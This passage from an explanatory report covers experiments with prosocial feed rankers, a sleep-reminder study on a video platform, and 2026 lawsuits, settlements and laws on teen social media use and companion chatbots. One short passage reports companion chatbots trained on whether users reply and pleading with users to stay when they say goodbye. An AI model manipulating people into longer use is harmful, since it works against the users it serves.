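The other three rankers brought in new posts. The stereotype ranker replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mostly with posts that defied expectations, such as a prominent conservative praising a Democrat. The approval ranker replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both average Democrats and average Republicans would value. The news ranker added stories from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, matched to topics the user had already seen.

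The table gives the effect of each ranker. The first two columns of figures are in standard deviations, and the rest are in minutes a day. Asterisks mark results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarisation | Quality of experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive posts up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Constructive up, toxic down | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
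| Defies stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Approved by both sides | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Adds news | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Across all five rankers, polarisation fell by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people rated the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. That gap has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the change would reverse two and a half years of growth. People seemed to feel slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, though neither shift is statistically significant by itself.

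This evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, and ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive even if nothing has changed. The fall in polarisation would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for this, and the thermometer result alone just misses the 5% threshold. But all five rankers moved polarisation in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had already found a similar effect. A change of 0.03 standard deviations is also about the smallest that the Meta trials could have detected, so their results don't contradict this one.

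In the headline figures, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Stray and colleagues present these as averages for all five rankers, but they probably describe only the two reordering rankers, because they are almost identical to a separate estimate for those two alone. A simple average of the table's five results for X is lower, a rise of about 0.13 minutes, because the approval ranker cut time on X by half a minute.

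The researchers call the effects on engagement small, which is true in minutes. But participants spent only about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook in the browser, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit, so the changes amount to losses of about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and a gain of 11% on X. A company that adopts changes worth a fraction of a per cent would regard a 7% loss as very large. The gain on X suggests that X's own ranking was producing less use than it could have, even by the company's own standards.

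**Experience.** The surveys asked whether people had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been affected negatively or seen something bad for the world. Answers got slightly worse overall, by 0.038 standard deviations, and this result would remain statistically significant after correcting for ten tests. Most of the decline came from the news and stereotype rankers. News can be upsetting, and both rankers put posts from unfamiliar accounts into people's feeds.

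The experiment found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. It also found no effect on knowledge of the news, even among people who got extra news.

### What a browser extension cannot reach

The extension worked only in desktop browsers, but most people use social media mainly on their phones. The researchers chose people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. They still couldn't change what participants saw on their phones, which probably made the effects smaller. They also couldn't tell whether people who used Facebook less on their computers made up for it on their phones.

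The participants were unusual in other ways. The researchers contacted more than 250,000 people to find them, and 62% of the final group were Democrats or leaned that way. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, only 3,739 answered the last survey. People left the treated and comparison groups at similar rates, so comparing them is probably fair. But people willing to keep such an extension for months may react differently from others.

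Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because creators would have a reason to write more constructive posts. That is plausible, given what publishers and political parties told Facebook about its 2018 change. But creators could also game the new ranking, for instance by phrasing insults in compassionate language.

### Controls that few people use

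A company could avoid some of these judgements by letting users choose what they see. But on most of the platforms in the workshop, no more than a few per cent of users changed any ranking setting beyond following accounts. Prompts and more visible buttons can increase participation, and one platform raised it as much as tenfold.

Defaults matter more. According to an internal Meta document quoted in a lawsuit, only 0.72% of people hid like counts on posts when they had to turn the setting on. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. Neither figure measures what users prefer, because most people leave most settings alone.

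Even a rarely used button can improve everyone's feed if the company trains a model on when people press it. Facebook used presses of the small X in the corner of posts to predict which posts people would dislike. Adding that prediction to the ranking led to a 3.3% rise in a measure of whether posts were worth people's time and cut viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%. Organised groups can abuse such buttons to bury their opponents' posts, so some platforms limit how much the buttons affect ranking.

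Stray told Hendrix that language models might let people ask an app for fewer videos about trains, or for something more cheerful. Others at the workshop doubted that people who won't press a button would write a sentence. A request in words could still cover preferences that no button does, such as seeing a friend's baby photographs but not parenting advice.

### When a sleep reminder kept people awake

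Companies can also try to change behaviour with messages, while leaving the ranking as it is. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied one attempt on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. In spring 2022 the company got 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to bed. For about a week, it ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, until each had received one.

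The researchers compared 100,000 of these users, who were scheduled to get reminders, with 100,000 others. Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the reminder group, and total use by 2.18%. Only 18% of that group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. Eight weeks after the campaign, the reminder group's late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues think the campaign unintentionally served as exploration, because the recommender learned from how people responded. It had previously underestimated some users' interest in celebrities, so it rarely showed them celebrity videos and collected little evidence that it was wrong. When people watched in response to the reminders, the system updated its estimate of their tastes and recommended more of what celebrity fans tend to like, including games and anime.

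Several findings support this explanation. The effect outlasted the campaign, and recommendations shifted most towards categories popular with celebrity fans. Time spent on live streams, which a different system handles, didn't change. But during the campaign, celebrity entertainment rose only from about 2.03% of recommended videos to 2.06%, a shift that seems too small to explain so much extra viewing by itself. The researchers suggest that the system also got better at choosing videos within each category. They can't rule out that the celebrities simply made the app more appealing.

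Whatever the exact cause, the company couldn't treat the reminder as separate from the recommender, because the recommender was trained on people's responses to it. The company might have avoided the problem by showing the message outside the feed or excluding the responses from training, though the experiment tested neither. The campaign would have looked successful if the test had counted only how many people saw the reminders.

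### Who should choose what a feed is for?

The news ranker in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge made people slightly less hostile to the other party but slightly worsened their experience. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much each outcome matters, which more data won't settle. Ranking by engagement also involves a choice of values, a point Iyer made to Hendrix.

When a company uses surveys to decide how to rank posts, it still influences the result because it writes the questions. Some workshop participants had tried different wordings to find ones that matched the quality measures they already used. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation. A company can use such a question to learn what people value, or to present a decision it has already made as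 the public's.

Ranking a feed by what people say they want can also have unwelcome results. In the Twitter audit described earlier, it reduced anger but left most attacks on political opponents in place. Such a feed could show people political posts they find agreeable and leave them as hostile to their opponents as before.

Bridging avoids that problem but favours views that already have broad support. If a small minority campaigned against an injustice that most people in both parties tolerate, its posts would score badly with both sides, however sound the argument. Someone also has to decide which divide to bridge, and a system built around Democrats and Republicans may miss conflicts over race, religion or class.

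The judgements built into the software can be just as contentious. The stereotype ranker excluded posts that a language model rated as strongly partisan or too pessimistic, a rule that could also remove accurate reports of a famine. Its designers set the cutoffs for these ratings by looking at examples themselves. The approval ranker relied on a language model's guesses about what each party's supporters would value, and the researchers did not systematically check those guesses. They say they wanted to make political conflict more constructive, not to eliminate it. They used established measures of hostility and empathy, but those measures still reflect a view of which kinds of conflict are healthy.

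The Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes letting people choose between recommenders and making companies publish enough for outsiders to judge them. At least one option would have to serve users' long-term value. Children would get such a feed by default, or one without personalisation if the company didn't know enough about what benefits them. Companies would also have to disclose their ranking weights and how they measure long-term value. The working group behind the proposal included Stray, Iyer and several others who contributed to the studies above, so its advice and much of the evidence for it come from the same circle of researchers.

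If people were only given a choice of feeds, most would keep the default, so whoever sets the default has most of the power. Disclosing how a feed is ranked would at least let others dispute the company's idea of long-term value. It would also help reveal misuse, because the tools that reduce hostility can increase it. Piccardi and colleagues used the same software to show some people fewer hostile posts and others more, and an ordinary user of X could not have known which feed they were getting.

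## What have courts and regulators found and required?

In 2026, two American juries and a judge held Meta responsible for harm to young people, and one of the juries also found against YouTube. The European Commission accused Meta and TikTok that year of breaking EU law through addictive design. Most of these decisions can be appealed or are not yet rulings. The questions involved also differ from those in the research on young people described earlier. A jury may have to decide whether a company harmed one woman or misled the public in one state, while researchers estimate average effects across whole populations.

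### New Mexico's case against Meta

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. The state alleged that Meta's design choices and deceptive statements, rather than its users' posts, had exposed children to harms including sexual exploitation, according to the New Mexico Legislature's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). The court tried the state's two claims separately.

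The first claim, under the state's consumer protection law, went to a jury in February 2026. On 24 March the jury found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026).

The state's second claim was that Instagram and Facebook were a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that harms a whole community. Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard it without a jury in May and agreed with the state on 6 August. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address the harm, including $420 million for treatment.

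Biedscheid compared Meta's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to their pollution. A factory owner can be liable for dirty air even if other factories also pollute, so the state did not have to prove that Meta alone had caused the mental health crisis. IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital Superfund site* points out that Meta had introduced the comparison itself to try to limit what the judge could order.

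KANW (2026) reports that the ruling blamed addictive algorithms, but the case also concerned features that helped adults contact children. The $942 million total therefore does not measure the harm from engagement optimisation alone.

Biedscheid also ordered a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, restrictions on AI chatbots and warnings on the platforms. According to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026), these measures cover only children in New Mexico and have no deadline, and Meta said it would appeal.

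### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March, the day after the New Mexico jury's verdict, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. The jury decided that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming her, awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

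A substantial factor need not be the only cause, or even the main one. The case, like the inquest into Molly Russell's death, concerned only one person.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict on 9 June and denied Meta and Google a new trial, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal in July, so the verdict is not final. The award is small for companies of their size, but thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. If 2,000 plaintiffs each won $6 million, the companies would owe $12 billion.

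### Meta's settlement with 47 states

A coalition of states sued Meta in federal court in 2023, and the trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. The states alleged that Meta had designed features that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers, misled the public about the risks and illegally collected data on children under 13, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company had focused on how often and how long people used its products, even when this harmed their mental health. He said Meta earns nothing from people who put its apps down, according to Ortutay's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

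Meta settled on 26 August, before Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify. The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered it as a consent judgment the same day, which made its terms a court order. This ended the states' case, but no court decided whether their allegations were true, and Meta denies them. Individuals and schools can still sue, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

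The main payments in Meta's settlement with the states total $16.7 billion over ten years. Of this, $11.7 billion is guaranteed and $5.0 billion depends largely on what Meta's rivals do. Two smaller payments, mostly for older claims about Facebook users' data, bring the maximum to $17.2 billion, by the calculation in PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Meta's figure of $18 billion apparently includes a separate award for Texas, according to AP's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

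The table gives the main rules for users aged 13 to 17 in the states that signed.

| Subject | What Meta must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks | Interrupt use after 60 and 90 minutes in a day, and show a notice after 15 minutes without a break | Late December 2026 |
| Feed | Offer a chronological feed as an option | Late December 2026 |
| Daily use | Stop access after two hours in total on Instagram and Facebook | Late February 2027 |
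| Night | Block access from midnight to 6 a.m. | Late February 2027 |
| Notifications | Silence most of them from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours | Late February 2027 |
| Likes | Hide the number of likes and reactions | Late February 2027 |
| Age | Check the age of every user | August 2027 |

Only a supervising parent can relax the daily limit, the night block or the rule on likes. Time spent on messaging or on videos of at least 22 minutes does not count towards the two-hour limit, so Meta could gain by steering teenagers towards longer videos. It is not allowed to suggest them when a teenager reaches the limit.

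The settlement also limits error rates for the age checks. A method licensed from another company may misclassify no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults. With 100,000 users in each group, up to 13,000 teenagers could still get adult accounts. Meta must treat new users as teenagers if it has not checked their age within 14 days.

Before approving the deal, Gonzalez Rogers raised concerns that the parental controls could be bypassed and that some teenagers have parents who can't or won't supervise them, the Daily Journal reports. Strict defaults partly address the second concern, because the two-hour limit stays in place for teenagers without a supervising parent.

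At the start of December 2026, the judgment was in force, but the deadlines for the new limits had not passed. An independent auditor will check how Meta implements the limits and publish summaries, the first no earlier than late 2027.

### Does the settlement change the ranking?

Meta is allowed to keep ranking teenagers' default feeds by predicted engagement. It must offer each new teenage user a chronological feed and repeat the offer every 90 days unless the user turns the reminders off. It can't preselect or favour either answer. Parents who supervise an account can impose the chronological feed. Few people use optional controls, as the previous section described, but a repeated question should reach more people than a setting buried in a menu.

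One clause deals more directly with the recommender. It requires Meta to keep measures that interrupt repeated exposure to posts that are acceptable individually but may be harmful in large numbers, such as posts about weight loss, muscular bodies or emotional distress. Cristiana Firullo's smoothie and exercise videos were of this kind. Meta says it already does this on Instagram, so the clause may change little there.

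The daily limit removes much of Meta's financial incentive to hold the heaviest users for longer but leaves it intact for everyone else. A new ranking model that raises a teenager's use from 40 to 50 minutes a day still brings in more advertising money, while one that would raise it from 115 to 130 gains only five minutes before the limit applies.

A teenager who reaches the limit can also open TikTok. In the 2020 trial described earlier, adults who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps. The settlement includes stricter restrictions meant to address this, which would apply if Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube all accept comparable terms. The limit would then fall to 60 minutes on each app, and the night block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026).

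The $5.0 billion in conditional payments gives the states a strong reason to pursue the other companies. Gonzalez Rogers questioned whether the payments would ever fall due, since those companies had not agreed to anything. The parties replied that states are already suing those companies or seeking laws that would impose similar duties.

New Mexico did not join the settlement. Its limit of 90 hours a month averages about three hours a day, compared with two in the other states. Because the limit is monthly, a teenager could still use ten hours in one day.

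### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act, an EU law passed in 2022, places its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, each platform must assess the "systemic risks" that come from its design, including its recommender systems. These risks include harm to children, elections, and physical and mental well-being. The company must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce them, and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion for Meta based on its 2025 revenue.

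The law allows engagement optimisation, such as ranking posts by predicted clicks, if the platform has properly assessed the risks and done enough to address them. Disputes therefore tend to be about what counts as enough.

These platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. A chronological feed meets this requirement. A list of the week's most-watched videos would also meet it because everyone gets the same list, even though it ranks by engagement. Companies do not have to make the unprofiled version the default.

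In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram a direct way to choose a feed without profiling, and to stop switching them back to a profiled one when they closed the app. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had brought the case. Meta said it would appeal.

### The preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta

A preliminary finding under the Digital Services Act is closer to a charge than a verdict. The Commission sets out its case, and the company can inspect the evidence, reply, and offer binding changes. The Commission then decides whether the company broke the law, and the company can challenge that decision in the EU's courts. The process can be slow. X received preliminary findings in July 2024 and a €120 million fine in December 2025. That case concerned matters such as its blue ticks and advertising records, not how it ranks posts.

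**TikTok's design.** On 6 February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender made TikTok addictive. It said that constant new videos shift users' brains into "autopilot mode". This is much like the impulsive system in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues. The Commission also said that TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long children used the app at night and how often people opened it, and that its time-management tools were too easy to dismiss.

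The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) proposes remedies including phasing out infinite scroll, adding effective breaks and adapting the recommender. These go further than the American settlement, which leaves Meta's default ranking unchanged. TikTok rejected the findings as false and said it would contest them.

PPC Land reports that on 10 July the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding against Meta over Instagram and Facebook, naming the same four kinds of feature. In April it had issued separate preliminary findings that Meta was failing to keep children under 13 off both services.

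**TikTok's "For You" feed.** The third finding, on 6 November, is about rabbit holes. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission criticises both TikTok's assessment of this risk and its attempts to reduce it. TikTok disputes what the Commission says, but results from Amnesty International's test accounts support the Commission's description of how the feed behaves.

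The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law meant to cover addictive design and manipulative interfaces across a much wider range of businesses, including game companies and shops. In its work programme, the Commission scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, so companies are unlikely to face new duties for some time after that.

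### State laws on feeds for minors

New York and California passed laws in 2024 that restrict what they call addictive feeds. New York's SAFE for Kids Act bars platforms from giving under-18s a feed based on their personal data unless a parent consents, and bans notifications about such feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. The act takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the rules she proposed in September 2025.

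California's law, SB 976, has a similar rule on feeds. At first it applied only where a company actually knew that a user was a minor. From 1 January 2027, companies must take reasonable steps to establish that a user is an adult before providing such a feed.

Both laws target personalisation, which is different from engagement optimisation. A platform could rank posts by how many angry replies they got and show every teenager in California the same list without using personal data. It would need a parent's consent to show a teenager a feed trained on their own answers about which posts were worth their time, even if that feed served them better.

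NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged California's law. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block the main rule on feeds. The court said that whether a feed expresses a company's views depends on how its algorithm works, and that a trade group could not establish this for all its members at once. But it did block a requirement to hide like counts by default, because the state had less restrictive ways to protect children. Meta accepted the same restriction in its settlement a year later, as a company can agree to terms that a legislature might not be able to impose.

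Google and Meta filed their own suits against California's restrictions in November 2025. According to PPC Land, a federal judge ruled against Meta and TikTok in August 2026 in a case over a California law on design for minors, finding that minors' algorithmic feeds are not protected speech. The ruling does not bind other courts because it came from a single trial judge.

### State laws on companion chatbots

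New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Companies must have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts, and must remind users at least every three hours of continued use that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a procedure for suicidal thoughts. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also have measures against sexually explicit material and remind the user every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation of the California law can sue for at least $1,000.

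An early version of California's bill would also have required companies to prevent unpredictable rewards and other techniques that encourage more use. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. The final law does not forbid companies from training a chatbot on whether users reply, as Chai did, or from having it answer a goodbye with a plea to stay. A reminder every three hours would also be too infrequent to address the pressure in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, where the extra conversation lasted less than two minutes.

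A company challenging such rules could argue that a chatbot's words are protected speech. A federal judge in Florida considered that argument in May 2025, in a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used Character.ai. She said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and let most of the case proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her decision.

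### Is ranking a product design or protected speech?

American companies have two main legal defences against these lawsuits and laws. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post. The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to regulate speech, including a newspaper's choice of which articles to print.

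**Section 230.** Companies argue that choosing which posts to show, and in what order, is publishing. They also argue that infinite scroll harms users only if the posts themselves are harmful, so a claim about design is really about other people's posts. A federal appeals court in New York accepted much of this reasoning in 2019, when it rejected a suit over Facebook's recommendations brought by victims of Hamas attacks. In 2023 Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who later approved the Meta settlement, also held that Section 230 blocked private plaintiffs' claims about several features, including algorithms that promote addictive engagement.

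Plaintiffs reply that they are suing over a defective product. They argue that autoplay can cost a child sleep whether the videos show football or self-harm, so the company could fix the problem without removing any post. In 2021 a federal appeals court in California allowed a lawsuit over a fatal car crash to proceed on similar grounds. The suit concerned a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast a user was moving. Massachusetts's highest court ruled in April 2026 that Section 230 does not automatically protect companies from claims about how they design their products, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026).

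The argument about design is stronger for autoplay and notifications than for ranking. A court can consider whether videos should start automatically without looking at what any of them contain. A claim that a feed recommended too many videos about suicide is harder to separate from their content. States can avoid this problem by suing over a company's own false statements about safety rather than other people's posts. New Mexico's first claim and much of the states' joint case took this approach.

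In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a platform engages in expression when it compiles and orders other people's posts according to its own standards. Companies rely on this to argue that the First Amendment bars a state from dictating how they arrange a feed. They also point out that teenagers have a right to receive speech, and that a law restricts that right if it makes posts harder to find.

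States answer that they are regulating how feeds work, regardless of what the posts contain. The Supreme Court left room for this argument by declining to rule on feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no content standards. If such a feed carries no message from the company, a state has much more freedom to restrict it.

X's published code shows why that line may be hard to draw. The weights in its ranking score don't depend on what a post is about. But other rules in the same system remove some posts and withhold credit from those designed to attract replies, which are judgements about what belongs in a feed. The weights also reflect someone's decision to count a reply as much as ten likes.

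The two defences also conflict. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia considered the death of a ten-year-old girl who had copied a "blackout challenge" that TikTok recommended to her. It reasoned that if a recommendation is the company's own speech, as *Moody* suggests, Section 230 does not protect it, because that law covers only other people's speech. Other appeals courts have treated recommendations as ordinary publishing, and the Supreme Court has not settled the disagreement.

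If courts protect only feeds that reflect a company's own standards, the alternatives in the previous section may have stronger constitutional protection than engagement ranking. A company that used bridging-based ranking would promote posts it considered constructive, which looks much more like an editor's choice than predicting clicks does. States might then be able to restrict engagement-ranked feeds for minors but unable to order companies to adopt a particular replacement.
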